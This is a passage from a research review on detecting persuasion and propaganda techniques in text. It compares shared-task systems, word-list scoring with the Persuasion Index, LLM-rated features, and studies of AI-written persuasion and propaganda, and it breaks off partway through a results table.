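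A prompt for the same job typically lists the techniques, sometimes with definitions and examples, followed by the text and the required output format. *Fine-Tuned Transformers for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Loginova, 2025) asked LLMs to return the start position, end position and technique for each span. *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) had the model copy the span word for word, and also used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers.

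Long lists of definitions may overload a model. Jose and Greenstadt divided the 25 techniques between two prompts. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) has the model choose one of seven broad categories first and then the exact technique. Another team in the Slavic competition had an LLM rewrite the definitions. This improved its results, although Butkienė and colleagues note that the gains varied greatly between techniques and languages.

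Adding examples to the prompt can improve detection with one model and worsen it with another. When Loginova added randomly chosen examples to a yes-or-no prompt, F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, stayed at 0.83 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.79 to 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Users therefore still need labelled text to test whether a prompt works.

### Detecting persuasion and naming the technique

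In the Slavic competition's detection task, systems decided whether a paragraph contained any of the 25 techniques. In the naming task, they listed which ones. Loginova reports an F1 of 0.92 for detection, but that score is for Croatian alone, which had only 74 test paragraphs. The table compares her fine-tuned system with the best system in each language. It also shows the F1 a detector would get by flagging every paragraph, calculated from the share of paragraphs that contain a technique.

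| Language | Detection: flag everything | Detection: Loginova | Detection: best system | Naming (macro F1): Loginova | Naming (macro F1): best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

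The Russian detection scores are less impressive than they look, because three quarters of the Russian paragraphs contain a technique. Flagging every paragraph would give an F1 of 0.86, which is higher than the score of Loginova's system and almost equal to the winner's. The Slovene result is much stronger, since only a third of the Slovene paragraphs contain a technique.

Naming the technique is far harder. Jose and Greenstadt had the best macro F1 in every language except Croatian, where a team using fine-tuned transformers won. On micro F1, which gives common techniques more weight, the winning scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. In their overview of the competition, Piskorski and colleagues judge that results for even the easier techniques are "still below usable levels".

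The system that was best at naming techniques was among the weakest at detecting whether a text used any, with an F1 of 0.62 in Slovene. One likely reason is that it flagged a text if it found any of the 25 techniques, which gave it 25 chances for a false alarm. Loginova had a similar problem with 25 separate classifiers. Individually, they had an average F1 of 0.81, but combining them so that one positive answer was enough to flag a text gave an F1 of only 0.64.

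### Results for reasoning models

Reasoning models are LLMs trained to work through a problem before answering. In *An empirical evaluation of reasoning models for classifying information manipulation techniques*, Boiko and Danylov tested several on the SemEval-2020 data without fine-tuning. The models clearly beat earlier trained systems on techniques that depend on cultural context, emotional weight or indirect logic, but more reasoning sometimes made the results worse on structurally simple tasks. Boiko and Danylov suggest dividing the work between specialised models instead of sending everything to one large model.

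Afroz and colleagues had ordinary LLMs write an explanation before marking any spans. For each labelled training article, the model produced an explanation and a set of spans, then produced new ones using explanations from other articles as examples. If the new spans matched the human labels better, the program kept the new explanation. After 25 rounds, the model used a few of the final explanations as examples when marking unseen articles.

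On Indian news, this method had an average F1 of 0.36 across techniques, compared with 0.26 for a plain prompt and 0.41 for fine-tuning the same model. On the English SemEval-2020 corpus, its best score was 0.20, compared with 0.24 for fine-tuning. The ranking depends on how partial matches are counted. Under SemEval's own scoring rule, the method beat fine-tuning on Indian news by 0.28 to 0.21, but on English news it scored 0.12, compared with 0.16 for a prompt with a single example. Explanations may make a detector easier to check, but these results do not show that they reliably make it more accurate.

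Rizgelienė and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Lithuanian classifiers outperformed GPT-5.3, a newer general-purpose model, on every technique except comparisons to Hitler or Stalin. This result depends on first narrowing the text down to persuasive spans. When the classifiers read every sentence instead, GPT-5.3 did better on five of the nine techniques with the better of its two prompts.

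Averaged over all nine, the classifiers that read every sentence scored 0.58 and GPT-5.3, given no examples, scored 0.54. Both scores are low. The measure averages the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", so a program that never reports a technique found in 2% of sentences would still score about 0.50. Butkienė and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and several other LLMs on Lithuanian comments and concluded that they were not yet good enough to produce even draft labels.

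### Rare and subtle techniques

Detection scores differ widely between techniques, which an average doesn't show. Piskorski and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer for each language in their 2026 corpus to identify the techniques used in a sentence. The table gives the F1 scores for some techniques, with the number of training sentences in brackets.

| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish |
|---|---|---|
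| Name calling | 0.68 (233) | 0.27 (66) |
| Loaded language | 0.42 (223) | 0.59 (294) |
| Appeal to values | 0 (41) | 0.61 (176) |
| Appeal to authority | 0 (35) | 0.61 (71) |
| Appeal to fear | 0.40 (70) | 0.41 (144) |
| Whataboutism | 0.17 (57) | 0 (16) |
| False dilemma | 0.20 (64) | 0 (35) |
| False equivalence | 0 (49) | 0 (34) |
| Obfuscation | 0.08 (102) | 0 (49) |
| Repetition | 0.17 (82) | 0.21 (176) |

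Training data explains much of the pattern. Name calling is easier to detect in Bulgarian and appeals to values are easier to detect in Polish, and in each case that language has several times as many examples of the technique. Many of the scores are imprecise, though. The Polish test set has only 12 appeals to authority, so a few different answers would noticeably change the F1 score. Usai, Mura and colleagues found the same imbalance in nearly all of the ten corpora they reviewed in *Exploring the Dataset Landscape for Automated Propaganda Detection*, and rare techniques often had F1 scores close to zero.

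More training examples will not make every technique detectable. Obfuscation has 102 Bulgarian training sentences and is still almost undetectable, perhaps because it is a lack of clarity rather than any particular wording. Repetition usually can't be identified from a single sentence, and Rizgelienė and colleagues left it out of their experiments for a related reason. But some rare techniques are easy to detect. Comparisons to Hitler or Stalin appear in only 114 of 1,000 articles in the Lithuanian corpus, but they tend to mention Nazism or fascism, and both people and programs recognise them well.

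### Overlapping labels and unclear boundaries

In the SemEval-2020 corpus, only 1.8% of spans have more than one technique, so the organisers could treat classification as choosing one label per span. Lithuanian annotators marked longer stretches, often whole sentences, and for most techniques more than half of the marked text also has another label. Rizgelienė and colleagues found that one model trained on all nine techniques together averaged 0.39 on the same measure, while nine separate classifiers averaged 0.58. Separate classifiers handle overlap better, but they don't use helpful connections between techniques, such as that appeals to popularity tend to occur alongside patriotic ones.

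Afroz and colleagues give examples of the remaining boundary errors. One detector correctly found an accusation that an organisation was misleading people, but also marked the request for proof that followed. Another prediction kept the phrase "targeting a particular community" but dropped the words identifying who was doing it and how. More seriously, the detector flagged "unlawful" in a passage that annotators considered neutral, and missed a sarcastic description of a government promise as "just a lollipop". An extra marked clause is a small nuisance to someone revising a draft, but a false alarm about a factual legal statement could lead them to remove accurate information.

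### New outlets, topics and languages

Detectors may learn the subject of a text instead of its persuasion techniques. In the 2026 Slavic corpus, appeals to values are more common in documents about abortion, and attempts to cast doubt are frequent in documents about the war in Ukraine. A classifier that relies on these associations could fail on a new topic. One team in the 2025 competition tried to prevent this by having GPT-4 rewrite training texts in a neutral style with the same meaning, so that its model had to separate style from content. The team had the best detection score in Croatian and tied for the best in Bulgarian, and the organisers think the rewriting probably helped.

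The competition results also suggest that genre can matter more than language. The training data included no Croatian parliamentary texts, yet Croatian had the highest scores for naming techniques, perhaps because systems had learned from debates in related languages. Scores were lowest for Russian, the only language whose test documents were not parliamentary debates. This comparison is tentative because the Croatian test set is small and the languages differ in other ways. The classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* also covers three languages absent from its training data, but its overall average does not show how much accuracy it loses on them.

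Afroz and colleagues attribute their weak results on English news to topic, but their own transfer test suggests that topic is at most part of the reason. Their Indian articles cover just two events, protests over a citizenship law and protests by farmers, so the examples in a prompt usually match the article's topic, while the English examples come from many unrelated stories. In the transfer test, the same model did better on English news with examples from the Indian protests (average F1 of up to 0.22) than with examples from English news (up to 0.17), even though the Indian examples came from a different country and subject.

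Adding training data from other sources does not reliably improve detection. Loginova added 2,821 labelled sentences from Russian state-backed and opposition news channels to her training set. F1 for detection rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with XLM-RoBERTa but fell from 0.79 to 0.76 with a smaller model. Across the competition, the organisers saw no relationship between extra data and better detection. Existing corpora also go out of date as events and slogans change, and Usai and colleagues found no evidence of updates to any of the ten they reviewed.

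## Scoring a text on many kinds of appeal at once

A single persuasiveness score doesn't show how a message persuades. Two appeals against plastic bottles could both score 7 out of 10, even if one cites a national waste survey and the other warns that the sea will be dead before today's children grow up. A reader checking these appeals should look up the survey in the first and ask whether the warning in the second is exaggerated, but the score doesn't show which check to make. The technique lists in the previous section separate some appeals, but they cover few of the ordinary means of persuasion, such as giving statistics, being polite or conceding a point.

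Gong and colleagues built the Persuasion Index, a free program that measures many kinds of appeal separately in English text. It gives 15 scores between 0 and 1, and each score averages several of the program's 55 smaller measurements, called sub-features.

### The fifteen dimensions

The table groups the dimensions under Aristotle's three headings, with the number of sub-features in brackets.

| Heading | Dimension | What the program looks for |
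|---|---|---|
| Logos | Evidence (3) | Numbers, citations, links, names of people and organisations |
| | Specificity (3) | Concrete words, exact dates and times, "you" |
| | Logic and cohesion (2) | "Because", "implies", "however", repeated content words |
| | Argumentation (4) | "Should", "given that", "in conclusion", examples and analogies |
| | Opponent's view (2) | "I see your point", with or without a "however" after it |
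| Ethos | Authority and credibility (5) | Titles, institutions, "studies show", "most people" |
| | Politeness (4) | "Please", "thank you", "good point", indirect requests |
| | Commitment (2) | "I have already", followed by proof of action |
| | Style (3) | Length, rare words, question marks, exclamation marks and quotation marks |
| Pathos | Sentiment (9) | Positive or negative tone, fear, anger, sadness, intense words |
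| | Impact (4) | Gains, losses, severe threats, future consequences |
| | Engagement (6) | "I", "we", "you", questions, past tense, imagery |
| | Reciprocity (3) | "Return the favor", shared benefits, "meet in the middle" |
| | Scarcity and urgency (2) | "Urgent", "immediately", "few left" |
| | Propaganda (3) | Loaded words, name-calling, "what about", "everyone" |

Some cues count towards several of the 15 dimensions, so the scores overlap. "According to" raises the scores for evidence, authority and propaganda, so a leaflet that properly credits its figures to a health department gets a slightly higher propaganda score. "Because" counts as both logic and argumentation. A high score is therefore best read together with the words that produced it.

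Studies also differ in what they count under the three headings, so two studies that report on "ethos" may have measured different things. Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026), in *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations*, trained a classifier to find ethos in social media posts. Its F1 was 0.93 on posts from the same collection but only 0.64 on a second dataset. In the first collection, ethos means praising or attacking someone's character, while in the second it means borrowing credibility, for instance by citing a Nobel laureate. The Persuasion Index mostly measures borrowed credibility.

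### Building the word lists

For some sub-features, the program uses search patterns or existing resources, such as published ratings of how concrete English words are. For the rest, Gong and colleagues built their own word lists. They started each list with a few seed words from persuasion research, then had an LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, add formal words, colloquial phrases, specialist terms and other variants, and rate its confidence in each suggestion.

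Three of the researchers checked a sample of 218 suggestions. They rejected 68% of those the LLM had rated low-confidence and 31% of those it had rated medium. They report rejecting 5.4% of the high-confidence suggestions, but their counts (8 of 52) give 15%. They discarded all the low-confidence suggestions, kept the high-confidence ones after a spot check, and divided the 1,440 medium ones among themselves. Their agreement on the sample, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56, so another team might well have kept different words.

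The finished program uses fixed lists and does not call a generative model, so the same text always gets the same scores.

### From matches to a score

Most sub-features use this formula:

score = 1 − e^(−k·r)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 words (strictly, tokens), k is 0.5 and e is about 2.718. One urgency phrase in a 50-word message gives r = 2 and a score of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. The same phrase in a 200-word message gives r = 0.5 and a score of about 0.22. Each further match adds less, so r = 4 gives 0.86 and r = 8 gives 0.98. Rarer cues score 1 if present and 0 if not.

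The score for a dimension is the average of its sub-feature scores. A 50-word message with one urgency phrase and no mention of limited supply scores 0.63 for urgency and 0 for scarcity, so its combined score is 0.32. The program reverses the score for cues that weaken an appeal, so hedges such as "might" lower the score for authority.

Two of the four vaccination messages in the opening section have a pressuring ending that includes "Decide today". If "today" is on the list of urgency cues, the true message with this ending scores about 0.81 for urgency, and the false one scores about 0.82 because it is one word shorter. The two plain messages score 0. The index therefore depends on the wording and not on whether the claim is true, as its designers intended.

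Dividing by length can understate the effect of a brief appeal in a long text. A false deadline at the end of a 1,000-word letter scores only 0.05, even if it is the sentence that makes the reader act.

### Negation, irony and quotation

As with other word lists, negating a phrase doesn't change most of the scores. Ordinary statements can also match the lists by accident, as when "The repair took only a day" counts towards both scarcity and urgency because it contains "only" and "day". Hedges are also a problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which uses word lists to measure stance in moral judgements, reports that its lists only partly capture phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

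Irony is even harder to score, because a sentence like "Sure, studies show that children love homework" counts as citing research. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their lists largely miss irony, sarcasm and implied meaning, as well as arguments that develop over several sentences.

Quotation matters most to people who correct misinformation. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A nurse who writes "A leaflet calls this vaccine 'deadly', and it is wrong" only mentions the word "deadly", but the index still counts it as a threat. The index detects the quotation marks only as a feature of style. More advanced detectors make similar mistakes. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that they can misclassify replies to hateful or misleading posts as harmful, and that teaching them the distinction reduces these errors.

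Word lists also miss appeals phrased in words they don't contain. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) compared exact word matching with a method that uses the same words but also recognises others with related meanings. Exact matching covered 32% of the test texts when measuring how specific people's goals were, and 10% when measuring their physical states. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.73 for goals but only 0.16 for physical states, which people often express indirectly. The method based on meaning did better on both coverage and agreement. Neither topic is a persuasive appeal, but writers can also easily convey fear and guilt without naming them.

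### Do the scores match what readers see?

To test the index against human judgement, Gong and colleagues paired texts that scored high on a dimension with texts that scored low. An annotator who could not see the scores chose the text that showed more of that quality. The choice matched the index in 249 of 289 pairs, or 86.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement was perfect for politeness, sentiment and style, but only 65% for specificity and 5 out of 9 for opponent's view, which is rare in these texts. This is good evidence that most dimensions measure roughly what their names suggest. But the test was easy because every pair contrasted a high score with a low one, so it doesn't show whether the index can help a communicator choose between two similar drafts.

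Another check split each word list into random halves and scored 1,052 arguments with each half. The average scores for the sub-features correlated at 0.90 between the halves, which shows only that both halves give a similar picture of which cues are common overall. Scores for individual arguments often differed between the halves, with correlations below 0.35 for 28 of the 30 sub-features tested and close to zero for scarcity and for logical distortions such as whataboutism.

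Low correlations are partly expected, since a short argument that contains "urgent" doesn't also need "immediately". But they still mean that a single missing synonym can change a text's score considerably, so an average over hundreds of texts is much more reliable than the score of any one text.

### Predicting which arguments persuade

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the 55 sub-features could predict persuasion in four public datasets, each of which defines it differently:

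- **UKP:** people recruited online chose the more convincing of two arguments from debate websites.
- **IBM:** annotators judged which of two arguments was of higher quality.
- **ChangeMyView:** on this Reddit forum, users post an opinion and give a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. A reply counts as persuasive if the original poster gave it one.
- **Anthropic:** participants in a study by the AI company rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. The argument counts as persuasive if the rating rose by more than one point.

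They fed the sub-features into logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each one a weight. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, and gave GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, a short prompt without examples. The table shows F1 scores. The "flag everything" column, calculated from their reported results, shows the F1 of a program that labels every text persuasive or, for pairs, always picks the first argument.

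| Dataset | Flag everything | Persuasion Index | RoBERTa (average of 10 runs) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| IBM | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Anthropic | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The index does well only on UKP. Its results on IBM and ChangeMyView look slightly better when measured by accuracy. It was right 59% of the time on both, while always giving the more common answer would be right 51% of the time on IBM and 52% on ChangeMyView. On the Anthropic data, the index was right 53% of the time, whereas answering "not persuasive" every time would be right 67% of the time. GPT-4o did no better there because it called almost every argument persuasive.

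The UKP labels record which argument sounds convincing to an onlooker, while the ChangeMyView and Anthropic labels record whether someone changed their mind, which depends heavily on what that person believed beforehand. This difference may explain part of the gap, but not the weak result on IBM, which also relies on onlookers.

The most useful sub-feature on UKP was length, which is not really a rhetorical appeal. Removing it hurt performance about as much as removing the whole style dimension, so some of the index's success may come from measuring how much people wrote.

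The comparison with other models is weak evidence, as Gong and colleagues partly acknowledge. They did not tune RoBERTa's settings, and its accuracy on UKP ranged from 52% to 85% across the ten runs, four of which beat the index's 77.5%. The test that found the index significantly better than RoBERTa on UKP used a separate RoBERTa run that was only 59.5% accurate. GPT-4o could also have done better with a fuller prompt, and much more capable LLMs are now available.

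### Weights that change with the setting

The table gives some of the regression weights for the simpler model, which uses only the 15 dimension scores. A positive weight means that persuasive texts tend to score higher on that dimension, and a dagger marks weights that differ statistically significantly from zero (p < 0.05).

| Dimension | UKP | IBM | ChangeMyView | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
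| Evidence | 0.49† | 0.14† | 0.15† | −0.03 |
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49† | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | 0.26† | 0.22† | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Authority and credibility | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Engagement | −0.14† | −0.27† | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Propaganda | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.12† |

A rise of one standard deviation in evidence multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.6 on UKP and about 1.2 on ChangeMyView, and makes no detectable difference on the Anthropic data. No dimension in the table has a clear effect in all four datasets. Gong and colleagues highlight that the weight for engagement is negative in all four datasets, but two of those weights could easily be zero.

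Weights also vary by topic. In the UKP debates, evidence matters most in the debate on banning plastic bottles (1.48), politeness in the one on abortion (1.43) and urgency in the one on whether to report a spouse who has committed murder (1.18). These differences are plausible, but each topic has only 56 to 70 distinct arguments, so some are probably due to chance.

In the IBM data, the appeals that worked also depended on stance. Arguments for a proposal did better with explicit claims, authority and urgency, while arguments against it did better with evidence and concessions. On both sides, the weights were positive for sentiment and negative for engagement.

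Other research found a different result for authority. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored persuasive dialogues for logos, pathos and ethos. Beliefs changed less in dialogues with more ethos, both among its 32 participants and in 750 cases from an earlier experiment. Logos and pathos were not clearly associated with belief change. All of these results are correlations, and only controlled experiments can show whether adding a cue changes anyone's mind.

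The index's web version can combine the 15 scores into an overall persuasiveness score, using weights from whichever dataset the user selects. The unstable weights are a good reason to ignore this overall score, but they don't affect the separate scores. For example, statistics in a text would add more to its overall score under the UKP weights than under the Anthropic ones.

### Having a language model rate the features

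An LLM can rate theory-based features directly, which avoids word lists and can take context into account. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, took eight features from an earlier experiment in which people rated messages. They include how interesting a message is, how interesting it would be if true, how truthful it seems and how likely people are to share it. The method has three steps:

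1. An LLM reads a ChangeMyView post with two replies, one of which changed the poster's mind, and rates each reply from one to five on every feature.
2. A regression model trained on the earlier experiment turns the ratings into a predicted change in belief.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees, uses the ratings and the prediction to classify each reply as successful or unsuccessful.

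The three-step method was 82% accurate with Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and about 73% accurate with two other LLMs. Asking Gemma 2 directly which reply was more persuasive gave 57% accuracy, as did a simple model based on word frequencies. Ratings of truthfulness were among the least useful for prediction.

An accuracy of 82% would be a large advance, but there are reasons for doubt. Hoang and colleagues call one of the eight features "influential" in the paper but labelled it "persuasive" in the prompt, so the method partly relies on the kind of overall score it was meant to replace. They did not compare the ratings with human ones. The LLM saw both replies together, but they do not say whether they shuffled the order.

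The order in which an LLM sees two replies can greatly affect which one it picks. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs could pick the more persuasive of two ChangeMyView replies. A newer Gemma model picked the successful reply 85% of the time when it came second and 31% of the time when it came first. If the earlier study always put the successful reply in the same position, its ratings could have reflected that position and so revealed the answer.

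Labruna and colleagues avoided this problem by having the LLM read each reply separately. For each of the six groups of techniques from the previous section, such as attack on reputation or distraction, the LLM wrote a short analysis and then gave a score from 1 to 10. A small neural network then compared the two replies' scores. The best accuracy was 64.5%, with OpenAI's o3, on a test set of the same size from the same collection. Asking o3 for a single score gave 55.5% without the original post and 59% with it.

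Breaking the judgement into parts therefore seems to help, though much less than the figure of 82% suggests. For each of the six scores, the LLM rated how persuasive the whole message was, not how much it used the strategy just analysed. A high score for distraction, for example, does not necessarily mean that the message used distraction.

### What transparency costs

Gong and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is smaller than people often assume. Their results only partly support this. On UKP, where the text helps predict the outcome, GPT-4o was 8 percentage points more accurate than the index even with a minimal prompt. On ChangeMyView, the index did better, but neither did much better than guessing. Using an interpretable model appears to sacrifice little accuracy when no model can predict the outcome well.

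The greater weakness of fixed lists is in measuring the appeals, because they cannot distinguish a threat from a denial of one. An LLM is much more likely to get such sentences right. But errors in the index are easy to find. A user who is surprised by a high scarcity score can trace it to the word "only", dismiss the score and remove the word from the list. When an LLM rates a message 4 out of 5 for interest, the rating can't be traced to a particular word. The LLM can write an explanation, but this may not reflect how it arrived at the rating. Ratings also vary between LLMs, as the gap between 73% and 82% shows.

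The index can use both search patterns and an LLM, because its 15 dimensions do not depend on how a program measures them. Search patterns are adequate for numbers and links. An LLM could score the dimensions that patterns measure poorly, such as opponent's view, or check whether a threatening phrase is negated or quoted. The scores would be somewhat less consistent, and someone would first have to test the new detectors against human labels. Currently, the index is most useful for comparing large groups of texts, or for checking that two versions of a message differ mainly in the appeal their author meant to change.

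## Detecting persuasion written by AI

Researchers have mostly trained and tested persuasion detectors on human writing. Language models now write persuasive text too, and detectors could do worse on it if the models persuade differently than people do. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* tests this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

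### Building Persuaficial

The researchers started from human texts in three existing datasets: news articles in all six languages, English posts on X by diplomats and officials, and English replies from the ChangeMyView forum. For each dataset and language, they took about 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive ones. Four LLMs (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then produced a new version of every persuasive text in each of four ways:

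- **Paraphrase:** keep the meaning and the level of persuasion.
- **Intensified rewriting:** keep the meaning but strengthen the persuasion.
- **Subtle rewriting:** keep the meaning and the techniques but make the persuasion harder to detect.
- **Free generation:** write a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary of the original.

Two annotators checked samples of the English material, and both judged about 91.2% of 200 summaries to be factually faithful. They then checked 400 finished texts for factual accuracy, the presence of persuasion and compliance with the instructions. Both annotators passed 88.2% of the texts on all three criteria, and 97.7% on persuasion and compliance alone.

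The same four LLMs also served as detectors. Each read a text and answered yes or no, using a short definition of persuasion and the names of the six technique groups. The generating models had received the same definition and list.

### Results for the four kinds of text

Averaged across the three English datasets and four detectors, F1 was 20.4% lower for subtle rewriting than for the human originals and 0.7% lower for paraphrases, but 5.3% higher for intensified rewriting and 9.8% higher for free generation. These are relative changes, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 counts as 20%. The pattern was the same in the other five languages, where subtle rewriting lowered F1 by 9% to 43%.

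The F1 scores also make it possible to calculate how many texts each detector flagged, because every test on a dataset used the same 500 non-persuasive human texts, so a detector's number of false alarms stays constant. GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 of 0.897 on most of the freely generated news texts is consistent with flagging all 500 persuasive texts and raising 115 false alarms. With the same 115 false alarms, its F1 of 0.740 on human texts means it correctly flagged 361, or 72%. The table gives the share of English news texts that each detector flagged, calculated this way and averaged over the four generating models.

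| Detector | Human, not persuasive | Human, persuasive | Paraphrase | Intensified | Free generation | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 66% | 85% | 100% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 73% | 88% | 100% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 82% | 93% | 100% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 89% | 97% | 100% | 71% |

Freely generated text was probably so easy to detect because the models had been told to include persuasion and given the same list of techniques as the detectors.

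The ChangeMyView results are weak evidence about detection. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 81% of the persuasive human replies and 80% of the non-persuasive ones, presumably because the people who wrote the non-persuasive replies were also trying to persuade. Without ChangeMyView, the average drop for subtle rewriting is about 25%.

### Is subtle persuasion missed, or is there less of it?

An LLM that makes persuasion harder to detect may also make it weaker. For example, it might change "Don't be the parent who finds out too late" to "Some parents might later wish they had decided sooner". The new sentence still hints at regret but puts much less pressure on the reader. If a detector classifies it as not persuasive, the detector could be missing subtle persuasion, or it could be correct because little persuasion is left.

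The human checks suggest that detectors miss some persuasion. If the 400 checked texts were divided equally among the four methods, at most about 9 of the 100 subtle rewrites failed the checks on persuasion and instructions, yet GPT-4.1 Mini missed 69% of the subtle news texts. But the annotators only judged whether a text contained any persuasion, so a faint trace counted as much as a strong appeal. They could also compare each text with the original passage and the instructions, while the detectors were given only the finished text.

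The prompt also instructed the detectors to be very conservative and to answer "No" when not fully sure. This instruction applied to every kind of text, so it can't explain the drop by itself, but it makes a detector more likely to reject weak persuasion. The four models seem to have applied it differently. On human news, they all separated persuasive from non-persuasive texts about equally well, with a gap of 42 to 49 percentage points between the shares they flagged, but Gemini flagged more texts overall. On subtle rewrites, the gap shrank to 8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 30 for Gemma. A less cautious detector therefore finds more subtle persuasion but raises more false alarms, and even Gemma did clearly worse on subtle rewrites than on human text.

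Comparing a rewritten text with its original would show how much persuasion remains. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) compared 2,697 pairs of short texts this way. Annotators chose the more persuasive text in each pair and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61. These ratings measure how persuasive the language seems, which may differ from its effect on readers.

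Researchers could measure that effect by randomly assigning people to read an original text, its subtle rewrite or an unrelated text, and recording their opinions before and after. If the rewrite changed opinions as much as the original, the detectors would be missing effective persuasion. If only the original had an effect, "No" would often be a reasonable answer for the rewrite. The experiment would be uninformative if neither version had a measurable effect, which is possible for short news passages.

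Milder wording does not necessarily have less effect. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared political paragraphs that people wrote themselves with AI-generated versions that the same people had edited and approved. Readers rated the AI-assisted writers as less angry (by 3.7 points out of 100) but more confident (by 7.8) and more extreme (by 4.5). In follow-up studies, the more the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer, the more its writing persuaded them.

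Automated persuasion tests are a poor substitute for human readers. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) used nine such tests to rank the same 15 LLMs, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25 with one another.

### Signs of persuasion and signs of AI authorship

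The Persuaficial researchers also compared the style of 1,500 persuasive English texts with that of their AI-written counterparts, using a program that measures 196 features. For each feature they calculated Cohen's d, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, a value of 0.8 is large.

The AI texts generally had a more varied vocabulary, less repetition and fewer function words such as "the" and "of". They also used more commas and dashes and fewer inverted sentences. Other differences depended on the instructions. Intensified texts had more comparatives and superlatives, subtle ones had more plain statements and used "might" more often, and freely generated ones had more commands.

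Many of these differences are probably signs of AI authorship. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the effect size (d) for varied vocabulary was 0.82 in both paraphrases and subtle rewrites, although only the subtle rewrites were meant to change the persuasion. It was 1.41 for freely generated texts, but these averaged only about 60 words, compared with 117 for the human texts, and short texts naturally repeat fewer words. Commands and superlatives are more plausible signs of persuasion because they vary with the instructions.

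The researchers say they did not try to separate signs of persuasion from signs of AI writing. That would require AI-written texts that are not persuasive, and Persuaficial has none. Style alone distinguished GPT-4.1 Mini's persuasive texts from human ones with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.76 for paraphrases and 0.97 to 0.98 for free generation. If all the persuasive examples in a training set came from AI and all the others from people, a detector could score well just by recognising AI writing.

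*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that fake news detectors disproportionately flagged AI-written news as fake, even when it was true. Adding AI paraphrases of real news to the detectors' training data reduced the bias.

### Propaganda written by language models

*When Agents Persuade* includes AI-written non-propaganda as a control, which Persuaficial lacks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 wrote both propaganda and non-propaganda articles, based on one-sentence theses from news stories. The researchers then applied a classifier they had fine-tuned on human-written articles, where it had an F1 of 0.98.

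| Generating model | Propaganda flagged | Non-propaganda flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

The classifier flagged none of GPT-4o's non-propaganda, so it was clearly not just recognising AI writing. Three experts who checked 200 of Llama's articles agreed closely with the classifier (kappas of 0.86 to 0.97), so Llama's rate seems to be lower because some of its articles weren't propaganda, despite the instructions. A detector trained on human writing can therefore work well on AI text when the propaganda is blatant, although its false alarm rate varies greatly between models.

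A second set of classifiers checked each sentence for specific techniques. All three LLMs used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag waving than human propagandists did. Compared with the humans, GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear, while Llama used only a third as much name calling. The counts for flag waving may be too high, because the classifier flagged phrases such as "our state" even in a message about praying after an earthquake. The classifiers also flagged insults that an article merely quoted.

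The researchers then tried to make the models write less propaganda. A system prompt forbidding it had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on acceptable articles only. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer an acceptable article to an unacceptable one on the same thesis. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two in one step. The researchers then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new theses.

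| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
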